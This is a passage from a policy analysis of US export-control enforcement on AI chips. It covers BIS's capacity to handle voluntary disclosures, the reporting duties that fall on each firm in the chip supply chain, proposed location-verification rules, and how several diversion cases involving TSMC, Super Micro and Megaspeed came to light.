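| Investigating 80% more significant VSDs | 36 extra cases × 83 hours | About 3,000 | 1.4 |
| Screening tips | 480 tips × 3 hours | 1,440 | 0.7 |
| Investigating the tips that look good | 53 cases × 83 hours | About 4,400 | 2.1 |

On these numbers, the fast track frees only about a third of the time BIS needs for the extra serious disclosures. It could not free much more, because BIS was already spending little time on minor disclosures. Companies probably save more time, since their compliance officers can look at riskier sales instead of searching old invoices for typing errors.

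The three kinds of extra work add up to about four full-time jobs, or less than 3% of the agents' time. This seems hard to reconcile with Kessler's statement that enforcement staff have more leads than they can handle. The estimate is probably too low, because 83 hours a year is very little for a serious case. An agent with eight cases, a typical load at the FBI, could spend 260 hours a year on each. At that rate, the 89 extra cases would need about 11 agents.

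A case like Applied Materials would need far more than 260 hours, because agents had to trace dozens of machines and read a very large company's internal correspondence. A few more disclosures on that scale would add more to BIS's workload than hundreds of weak tips, each of which an analyst can close in an afternoon.

BIS doesn't have to put equal effort into every lead, though. Axelrod described the choice of investigations as "a zero-sum game" and began to measure the share that involved the technologies, buyers and uses that BIS worries about most. That share rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year. A detailed disclosure about AI servers could therefore replace a weaker case and leave the total workload unchanged. BIS can probably handle more good reports, provided that it is free to set others aside. It has less freedom to do that with significant VSDs, because OEE must investigate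 all of them.

More agents would also help. Peters told Congress that BIS would put its new money into hiring, analytics, international partnerships and training. But new agents take time to become useful, and in 2025 the agency was losing experienced people. Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that longtime senior officials left or were encouraged to leave, and that they took their expertise with them. A newcomer may need much longer than an experienced agent to see that a seemingly dull disclosure points to a larger scheme.

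### Bigger fines and less outreach

Axelrod credited the rise in disclosures to both the new policies and what he called the unit's "enhanced profile". By December 2024 he had given 18 formal speeches as part of an effort to persuade companies to invest in compliance. In 2024 BIS also held webinars for more than 50 universities, expanded a programme of regular contact from 29 universities to 40, and wrote new guidance for freight forwarders and banks. It analysed the VSDs that universities had filed to show others which mistakes were common.

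CSIS reported in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, and Powers made a similar observation in November. In January, Timura and Toussaint had already described many of the agency's activities as paused or slower.

BIS now reports its results largely in dollar amounts. Peters told Congress that export enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. For calendar 2025, the agency counts $324 million. This total is much larger than the civil settlements it announced because $216 million came from criminal cases.

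BIS has cut back its outreach but still does some. Its staff answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, though inquiries may have risen because exporters can no longer get their answers at seminars. In May 2025 the agency published guidance to help industry prevent the diversion of advanced chips, the subject on which it most needs reports. Peters also promised more outreach once BIS had the staff for it.

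A large fine mainly affects companies that know they have a problem and are deciding whether to disclose it. Companies like Coastal PVA and Exyte, which didn't realise that a rule applied to them, need outreach to learn that they have something to disclose. News of a record fine does teach some firms about the rules, and Bosch's prospective supplier evidently took note of Seagate's, but a small distributor in Johor is less likely to read American settlement orders.

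Personal contact may also encourage undecided companies to disclose. A compliance officer who has met an agent at a conference knows whom to call with an awkward question, and an informal call can become a disclosure. If a firm expects to hear from BIS only by subpoena, its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible. There is no direct evidence on how much this matters at BIS. Short and Toffel's results suggest that enforcement pressure matters a good deal, so tougher enforcement could offset some of the loss.

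The numbers of VSDs and tips for 2025 and 2026 might settle the question, but BIS has not published them in its annual report or testimony. Disclosures should have fallen as outreach slowed if Axelrod's explanation is right, or risen if the theory behind heavier penalties is. They could also have become fewer but more serious.

Because of the November 2026 licence rule, distributors and freight forwarders that handle AI chips in countries such as Malaysia may now be dealing with restricted goods for the first time. Some will break the rules without knowing it, and they will report the violations to BIS only if they later learn of them.

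## What chip companies can see, and what they must report

An AI accelerator, a chip designed to train and run AI models, passes through several companies on its way to its final user. Each sees a different part of the route, so whether a distributor or data-centre operator learns of a violation depends on which part it sees. A company that suspects diversion can generally choose whether to tell BIS. But since January 2025 BIS has required some companies to report routine facts about their customers and shipments.

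### One accelerator, from design to use

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designed the accelerators in the 64 servers that the hypothetical American maker sold to a Malaysian distributor. A foundry such as TSMC made the chips from the designer's files, and a packaging company joined each chip to its memory. The distributor might run the servers itself, resell them, or place them with an operator that rents computing power to remote users.

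| Company | What it sees | What it often can't see | What it could lose by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Serial numbers, direct customers, warranty claims | Who bought the finished server | Sales to a large customer |
| Foundry | Design files, wafer orders, approximate number of transistors | Who is behind the company that placed the order | Years of orders, and possibly a fine for earlier wafers |
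| Packaging company | The finished chip and its memory | Where the chip goes next | A packaging contract |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, the delivery address, repair requests | Resales after delivery | A distributor, and possibly a fine |
| Distributor | The next buyer, the payment, the freight forwarder | Later resales | The sale, its supplier and perhaps its business |
| Data-centre operator | Racks, power use, contracts, volume of network traffic | What tenants compute and who ultimately owns them | Rent |
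| Remote user | Its own work and its real owners | Where the chips are | Access to the chips |

The server maker can trace the accelerator as far as the distributor, and whoever runs it in Shenzhen can read its serial number. Diversion becomes visible only when someone combines those two pieces of information. In the earlier example, this happened by luck, because the Shenzhen company asked for a repair.

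A data-centre operator would notice if servers left the building, since racks would empty and power use would fall. It is less able to judge its tenants, because encryption hides what they compute, they can route their connections through another country, and the contract may name only a Singapore subsidiary. Not knowing the ultimate parent matters because the licence rules depend on where that parent is headquartered as well as on the buyer's address, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

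The companies closest to a diverted chip usually have the best evidence of the diversion and the strongest reasons not to report it. A reseller that makes a report may be admitting to its own crime, whereas a chip designer that reports a suspicious reseller loses one of its many sales channels.

### What counts as knowing

Civil liability generally does not require proof of intent, but some of the rules that matter most for AI chips apply only to a firm with "knowledge". These rules include the ban on dealing with goods involved in a violation and the November 2026 licence requirement for chips that will serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad.

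Under the EAR, a firm knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if the firm consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more. The definition gives no percentage for a "high probability".

Sellers are supposed to look for red flags, which are signs that a buyer may be planning something unlawful. BIS's general list includes customers that decline routine installation or maintenance and orders that name a freight forwarder as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS added signs specific to AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. One is a customer that never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the main controls began. Another is a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

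The power test is easy to apply. If each of the 64 servers holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the servers can together draw about 650 kilowatts before cooling. A distributor that says it will run them itself should be able to show an electricity supply of that size. If it can't, the maker has to resolve the question before shipping. If the maker ships anyway and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, BIS can argue that the maker knew they would be diverted.

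### A firm that looks less has less to report

Suppose two server makers sell to the same distributor. One compares the address on every repair request with its shipping records and finds a server in Shenzhen. The other lets distributors handle repairs and never sees an address. The first maker now has to decide whether to disclose, and risks a higher penalty if it deliberately stays silent about a violation of its own. The second doesn't face this decision because it has found nothing to disclose.

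BIS's customer guidance tells firms not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. A memo telling support staff to stop recording Chinese addresses would be strong evidence of wilful avoidance. But the same guidance says that an exporter need not verify its customer's statements unless there is a red flag or a specific requirement in the EAR. A chipmaker that chose a cheap repair system years ago, and never thought about diversion, may not have wilfully avoided anything.

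The November 2026 rule adds one such requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. A seller that never asks who owns a tenant or buyer is now in a weaker position. The duty is less effective against servers that disappear after delivery, because a firm can check a customer's owners thoroughly and still not know where the servers are a year later.

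### Reports that firms must already make

Existing reporting duties mostly cover who is buying chips and where the chips are supposed to go. They don't include a general duty to report suspected diversion.

| Source of the duty | Who reports | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry due-diligence rule, January 2025 | The foundry | Chips made for "authorised" designers, with customer-vetting forms | Every quarter | BIS |
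| Licence policy for certain chips to China, January 2026 | The licence applicant | The buyer's checks on remote users, certain remote users' names, independent tests of the chips | With the application | BIS |
| Five-country exclusion, November 2026 | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Shipments to qualifying US-headquartered buyers | As BIS instructs | BIS |
| Exemption for recommender systems, November 2026 | The firm relying on the exemption | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems | As BIS instructs | BIS |
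| Malaysian permit rule, July 2025 | The firm moving the chips | US AI chips leaving or passing through Malaysia | Before shipment | Malaysian authorities |

#### Foundries and packaging companies

After Huawei obtained chips from TSMC through front companies, BIS stopped relying on what designers told foundries about their chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. Unless the foundry can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence wherever a restricted chip would need one.

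It can do so if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets the conditions for "authorised" status. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a concern, generally fewer than 30 billion. Packaging companies are useful because a designer can split a powerful processor into smaller pieces, whose combined power is only apparent once they are joined.

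BIS knows less about authorised designers, so the foundry has to vet them and report on them every quarter. BIS could use those reports to notice, for example, that a small company with no known products has ordered thousands of wafers. The reporting delay is a weakness. If the foundry ships wafers in the first week of a quarter, BIS may not see the report until more than three months later.

In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed a cut-off date in this system, and the November rule then tightened the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

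#### Licensed sales to China

Licensing lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ask for information before a sale. For the chips it moved to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, BIS wants applicants to show how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote access. It also asks about certain remote users and requires independent testing.

The terms apply to many chips. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of roughly 880,000 less advanced American chips to buyers in China. The Pentagon has linked some of those buyers to China's military. So a seller can report everything BIS asks for and still make a sale that worries other parts of the government.

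#### The November 2026 rule

The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand applies only if the party making the shipment meets the reporting requirements. BIS calls the filing an "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns that the instructions for it may change.

A reporting mistake could therefore be expensive. Suppose an American cloud company buys $10 million of servers for its own data centre in Johor, and the seller forgets to report the sale. If the seller no longer qualifies for the exclusion as a result, it has made an unlicensed export with a maximum penalty of $20 million, even though nobody diverted the servers. OEE might treat the lapse as a minor violation because the sale would have been lawful with the right paperwork, and it would help if BIS said so.

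The exclusion removes only the licence requirement for the destination, so the American cloud company could still need a licence if it rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

That part of the rule fills a gap left by BIS's earlier advice. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under that advice, an operator in Malaysia that rented lawfully acquired chips to a Chinese company had no violation to disclose. BIS (2026) now wants the rules on remote access to match those on physical shipments.

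The new licence requirement applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The 64 servers in the example hold 512 H100s, which is below it. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 42 eight-chip servers would exceed the threshold.

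Morrison Foerster notes that operators must count data centres together if they share work as one system, so splitting a customer's work between two linked buildings doesn't avoid the threshold. If an operator starts serving Chinese companies on that scale long after buying the chips, it needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.

Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. An operator that applies must tell BIS about a Chinese customer it may never have mentioned, so the deadline could bring in more information than years of voluntary disclosure. An operator that continues without a licence risks "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every few years.

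However, Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. An operator that thinks its past rentals were lawful may hesitate to describe them in an application if BIS might disagree.

Rentals used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, don't need this licence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that this exemption also depends on reporting. An operator can check what a customer says it is doing, but the same chips can train a language model, and the operator can't easily distinguish the two uses when traffic is encrypted.

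BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would go further and require firms to report suspected diversion. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led a House version. As introduced, it would require a firm with a licence or other authorisation to export advanced chips to tell BIS promptly if it gets credible information that:

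- a chip is somewhere other than the location in the application;
- a chip has gone to a different user; or
- someone has tampered with a chip or tried to, for instance to fake its location.

If this had been law when the support engineer saw the Shenzhen address, the duty might still not have applied to the server maker, because it falls on firms that hold an authorisation and the October 2025 sale needed no licence. The same sale today would need a licence, so the duty would apply. It is less clear whether a seller using the five-country exclusion would count as holding an authorisation.

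The bill would also require advanced chips to have, before they are exported, some way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor.

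A fast response is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself. A slow response is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because a congested network can delay the response from a chip that never left Johor. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in storage or broken.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. It may pass as part of the annual defence package, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December 2026, so the reporting duty could still change or disappear.

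### Nvidia's location checks

Nvidia has promised some of this without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity. The announcement came before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared in Congress about matters including alleged smuggling by Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia will also hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang, and continue to check at customers' sites that chips are still where they are allowed to be.

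The requirement is a real change from a year earlier, when Nvidia presented location software as optional for customers. A designer that can check thousands of chips remotely could notice a diversion within days, while a site visit shows only what was there at the time. But the requirement covers only some data centres, and a smuggler would presumably avoid those or keep the chips offline.

It is also unclear what Nvidia would do with a bad result, since the commitments don't appear to include reporting it to BIS. If a customer diverted a chip that Nvidia had sold lawfully, the violation may be the customer's alone, in which case the penalty for deliberate non-disclosure would not apply to Nvidia. Nvidia could send BIS a tip or quietly stop supporting the chip. The Chip Security Act would remove that choice for the exports it covers.

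### Would compulsory reporting work better?

| | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Firms that notice a problem and choose to report it | All firms under the duty, except those that ignore it |
| Timeliness | The firm decides when to start, then has 180 days for a full account | A fixed schedule, or "promptly" under the Chip Security Act |
| Cost | Mostly on firms with a problem | On every firm under the duty |
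| False alarms | Probably fewer, since a report invites questions | Probably more, since a firm can be punished for not reporting |
| Proof of a breach | Often documents and a partial admission | Often thin, though a false or missing report is a breach in itself |

The strongest argument for compulsion is that it removes a competitive disadvantage. A distributor that asks awkward questions can lose customers to one that doesn't, and it loses fewer if every distributor has to ask. Representative Josh Gottheimer made a related point in support of a June 2026 bill that would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign entities are using data centres in the United States to train AI models, a use that may involve no chip export. He said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report misuse, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill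 would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

Companies object to the cost. Large chipmakers already have compliance departments, but a reseller with ten employees may have to hire a lawyer to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Powers argues that BIS has made this burden harder to manage by engaging less with industry. When a customer owns its computers through three holding companies, the task takes more work than "simply verifying the identity of their users", which is how Representative John Moolenaar, who also backs the cloud bill, described it.

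Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. That is a good argument against remote kill switches but a weaker one against location checks. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the Chip Security Act, has said that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's tool now makes it hard to argue that location checks are impractical, though the company could still reasonably prefer to design them itself.

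Compulsory reporting could also produce many false alarms. Suppose designers track 100,000 accelerators abroad, of which smugglers have diverted 100, and their tracking tool flags 90 of those and 1% of the other 99,900. BIS would receive 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one in 12 would be real. Firms could reduce the false alerts by grouping alerts by site and checking them before reporting, which is presumably why the Chip Security Act specifies "credible" information.

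BIS likewise acted on only about one in nine bank reports of suspected export evasion. The economist Előd Takáts explained part of the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If the government fines banks heavily for failing to report, they report transactions that barely look suspicious, and investigators struggle to pick out the important ones. A chip company that faces a large fine for not reporting and no penalty for a useless report would have the same incentive. The extra reports would be a serious problem for BIS, which has about 150 agents.

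Compulsory reports do make it easier for BIS to prove a breach. Suppose a reseller claims the five-country exclusion by naming an American parent company that doesn't exist. BIS can use company records to show that the report was false, without finding any servers. An honest report also helps because it records where the chips were meant to go. If someone later sends a tip about servers in Shenzhen, an agent can compare the tip with that record and ask the named buyer to show where its servers are.

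## How known chip diversions came to light

Five suspected diversions of AI chips are public in enough detail to show who knew first, who told the government, how long that took and how many chips had moved by then. A manufacturer clearly reported the matter to US authorities in only one of these cases, after an outside laboratory had told it what to look for.

### TSMC and Huawei: a laboratory opens a chip

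US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year. But Huawei kept selling its Ascend AI accelerators, and many outsiders assumed that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making them.

In autumn 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

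TSMC already had most of the evidence. It had Sophgo's design files, wafer orders and payments, and it had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the 2020 restrictions. But it apparently had not compared Sophgo's chip with one inside a Huawei product. TechInsights could make that comparison with a single accelerator and without access to any company's order records.

By then Huawei already had the 2.9 million dies. An Ascend 910B uses one die and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so Huawei had enough for up to 2.9 million 910Bs or about 1.45 million 910Cs. The date of TSMC's first shipment isn't public. Huawei was already selling the 910B in 2023, so the orders may have run for a year or more before anyone outside the scheme noticed.

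#### What the late report achieved

TSMC's report probably did more to prevent later diversions through front companies than to hurt Huawei. In November 2024, BIS sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued the due-diligence rule for foundries. These measures did not recover the dies Huawei already had, which it could keep using to build accelerators.

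Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Because the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million, or about $170 a die. BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty against TSMC since then.

TSMC could face a smaller penalty, or none, for at least two reasons. The rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei depends partly on what the manufacturer knew or had reason to know, so TSMC could argue that Sophgo had deceived it. TSMC could also claim credit for coming forward. TechInsights had gone to TSMC, not BIS, so TSMC's notice may well have arrived before any government inquiry. If the notice met the conditions of § 764.5 and the case was not egregious, the base penalty for $500 million of orders would be capped at $250 million instead of $500 million.

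### The Texas relabelling ring

The second case at first looked like ordinary trade in computer parts. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors announced the pleas that December, along with charges against two other men.

According to the court papers, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million that originated in China. Prosecutors allege that members of the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan", and described the chips in shipping papers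 as generic computer parts.

At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy between 5,300 and 6,400 of them. Fewer reached China, because agents seized some of the goods and the $160 million includes attempted exports.

Prosecutors have not said publicly what first alerted them to the scheme. Their announcement credits the investigating agencies and does not mention a manufacturer, competitor or employee as the source. One of the defendants allegedly discussed a story that employees could tell officials to get detained chips released, so the government had intercepted goods while the scheme was still running. The first lead might have come from customs officers who found a false description, a bank that flagged a transfer, or a seller that reported a strange buyer.

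The sellers did have warning signs to notice. Straw purchasers have to explain why they want hundreds of data-centre chips, and BIS's warning signs include a buyer that can't show it has the power and cooling to run them. But once a domestic buyer has paid and taken delivery in the United States, the seller has not exported anything and may never hear of the chips again.

### The California server case

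In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a large server builder in California, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The three include a co-founder of the company, but prosecutors did not charge the company itself. One of the three has since pleaded guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

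The indictment describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Intermediaries allegedly repacked servers in plain boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks of April and May 2025. If an eight-chip server cost $350,000, that was roughly 1,450 servers, or 11,700 chips. At that price, the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 57,000 chips, though prosecutors haven't shown that all of them were diverted.

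The server maker checked on its customer, but the alleged conspirators are accused of filling a warehouse with non-working dummy servers for inspectors to count. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real servers so that they could move the stickers to the dummies. An auditor who saw the right number of servers with the right serial numbers would have had little reason to report anything.

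A policy that relies on firms to disclose suits this case poorly. BIS gives credit only if senior management authorises the disclosure, and here a senior executive and board member was allegedly part of the scheme. The scheme was meant to deceive the compliance staff, whose suspicions might have led to a disclosure. A junior employee or a warehouse worker could have gone to the authorities alone, but BIS had no reward to offer.

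The charges describe what the defendants allegedly wrote to each other and did, but not how agents first heard of them, so the source of the lead is unknown. It could have come from Super Micro, a rival, an insider or an intercepted shipment. The charges came about ten months after the alleged three-week burst of deliveries, and a tip that arrived even a month late would have been too late to stop any of them.

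### An anonymous tip in Singapore

One case is publicly known to have followed a tip. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use about $390 million worth of servers they bought. A minister said police had acted after an anonymous tip. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and officials did not know at the time whether they had been sent elsewhere.

The sender could have been an employee, a competitor or a disappointed partner. They went to the Singaporean authorities, or at least prompted their inquiry, although BIS offered no reward. At the server price assumed above, the case involved about 8,900 chips.

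### Megaspeed: the government asks the seller

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, is the largest and least settled of the suspected cases. It denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal inquiry, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The company was not on the Entity List in mid-November 2026. As of 1 December, Public Trust Tracker's online record of the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), listed no public charges or court filings.

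*Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a newsletter post openly hostile to the company, cites Bloomberg's analysis of customs records, which found that roughly 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion had reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. That figure covers imports into Malaysia and doesn't show that any of the chips went on to China. Nobody has published a count of diverted chips, and it may be that none were diverted.

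#### How the inquiry began

The government's own account is in a joint statement of 17 November 2026 from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Other dates come from testimony and the press:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after its "proactive monitoring" had turned up suspicious activity, according to the joint statement.
- **Late 2024:** US authorities first asked for records related to Megaspeed, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026)).
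- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.
- **August 2025:** Teter reportedly contacted the investigators.
- **September 2025:** Singapore asked the US for help and later complained of receiving "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker.

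If the joint statement is right, the first lead came from officials rather than a seller, a competitor or an employee, which would be to BIS's credit. But "proactive monitoring" could include following up someone else's report. The two departments also had a reason to stress their own initiative, since critics were attacking their handling of the case at the time, and they used the statement to praise Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

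At least five months passed between the opening of the investigation and the May 2025 request, and Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June. The number of chips Megaspeed bought in that time isn't public. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

The Associated Press reports that Singaporean authorities are also investigating the case, looking at alleged false declarations about server purchases and whether servers sent to Malaysia ended up somewhere else. They did not find enough evidence to charge the executive they questioned. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips had not entered Singapore, which limits what its customs officers could have seen.

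#### The August 2025 emails

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported the most disputed part of the story. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary, Teter told BIS officials by email in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to approach them about the case. The staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book".

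Commerce has given a similar reply. Its spokesperson described the department as a whole as working "strictly by the book", and officials denied that the senior official concerned had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the inquiry.

The case went to the Justice Department later in 2025, but accounts of the reason differ. Public Trust Tracker cites the newspaper's sources as saying that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request because prosecutors were running a criminal inquiry. According to the Taiwanese report, the same newspaper traced the halt to Teter's approach. In their joint statement, the departments say only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection, and they do not mention the emails. A transfer to prosecutors is a normal step in a case that looks criminal, so the order of events does not by itself show that Nvidia's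 approach had any effect.

Congress has since asked why Teter contacted Commerce. In the newsletter *THE TETER TRANSCRIPTS*, Shalev (2026) reports that Nvidia's senior executives wanted answers after Singaporean authorities questioned the Megaspeed executive, and that Teter contacted Megaspeed's lawyer before he contacted Commerce. Two Republican committee chairmen give a less favorable account. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they describe Nvidia as engaging with the government in response to the Megaspeed executive's request for information about Singapore's investigation.

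There was also a conflict of interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged a personal relationship with that executive. Teter was asked whether Huang had wanted the contact with the government as a favour to her, and answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter maintained that he himself had acted for Nvidia, and Shalev reports that Teter learned of the relationship only shortly before the press revealed it in November 2026.

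A company that has just dropped a large customer has legitimate reasons to ask what the government knows. It may need the answer to decide whether to stop supplying the customer's affiliates, or whether it has a violation of its own to disclose. But investigators who answered would risk alerting the suspect, especially if the company was also in touch with the suspect's lawyer. The government was probably right to decline the meeting, whatever Nvidia's motive.

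### What Nvidia says it knew

Nvidia says it did not know of any diversion and acted before the government told it to. Gioino reports that, according to a spokesperson, the company blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 although Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on one company, as it did with Applied Materials over SMIC in 2020.

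Nvidia deserves some credit for blocking Megaspeed without being ordered to. But it did so a month after Commerce had asked for its Megaspeed records, and at least six months after the earlier request that Teter described. Teter, however, told the House committees that he ordered the block because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites for compliance checks, according to The Straits Times. He also told them that Nvidia did not inform the US government.

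That omission is a problem for an enforcement system that depends on information from sellers. If a customer has bought billions of dollars of chips and won't show them to its supplier, investigators have an obvious reason to look into it. BIS agents were preparing to inspect the same company that month, and knowing about the refusal could have helped them decide which sites to ask about. However, Nvidia had no general duty to report the refusal, and a refused visit does not prove a violation.

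#### The customer review

Nvidia had begun doing business with Megaspeed about three years earlier. A committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at that point and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days before. Teter agreed that Nvidia's review had found no red flags.

Megaspeed's ownership mattered legally even if the chips stayed in Malaysia, because sales to a buyer with a Chinese parent need a licence anywhere. In the Time article *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a network of companies. Dubitsky, citing the Financial Times, adds that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Neither a past investment nor a loan gives a company a Chinese parent, but both are reasons for a seller to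 ask who controls it.

Megaspeed, which Dubitsky dates to 2023, would also have matched BIS's warning sign about customers new to advanced chips. BIS published that sign in May 2025, long after Nvidia's review, so it is unfair to judge the review by it. But a customer with no revenue and a new, opaque owner should have prompted questions even without an official list.

#### What the executives told Congress

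Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them to China or planned to. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so Huang's statement could be true even if Nvidia "knew" in the legal sense. No agency or court has found that Nvidia knew.

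In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but under oath on 1 December 2026 he told House members that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Two days later he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

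The House committee's Republican majority lists basic questions that Huang could not answer, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling. He repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for compliance. The list is not neutral, because the committee is pursuing Huang and chose what to highlight, but nobody seems to have supplied the missing numbers since.

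When asked whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, Teter said he didn't think he knew "even today", and that nobody had raised a concern about diversion. He compared the chips to laptops and to Toyota trucks that end up in a war zone, saying that makers can't trace such products after a sale. That comparison may soon be out of date, because Nvidia had promised two days before his interview to require location checks at some foreign data centres.

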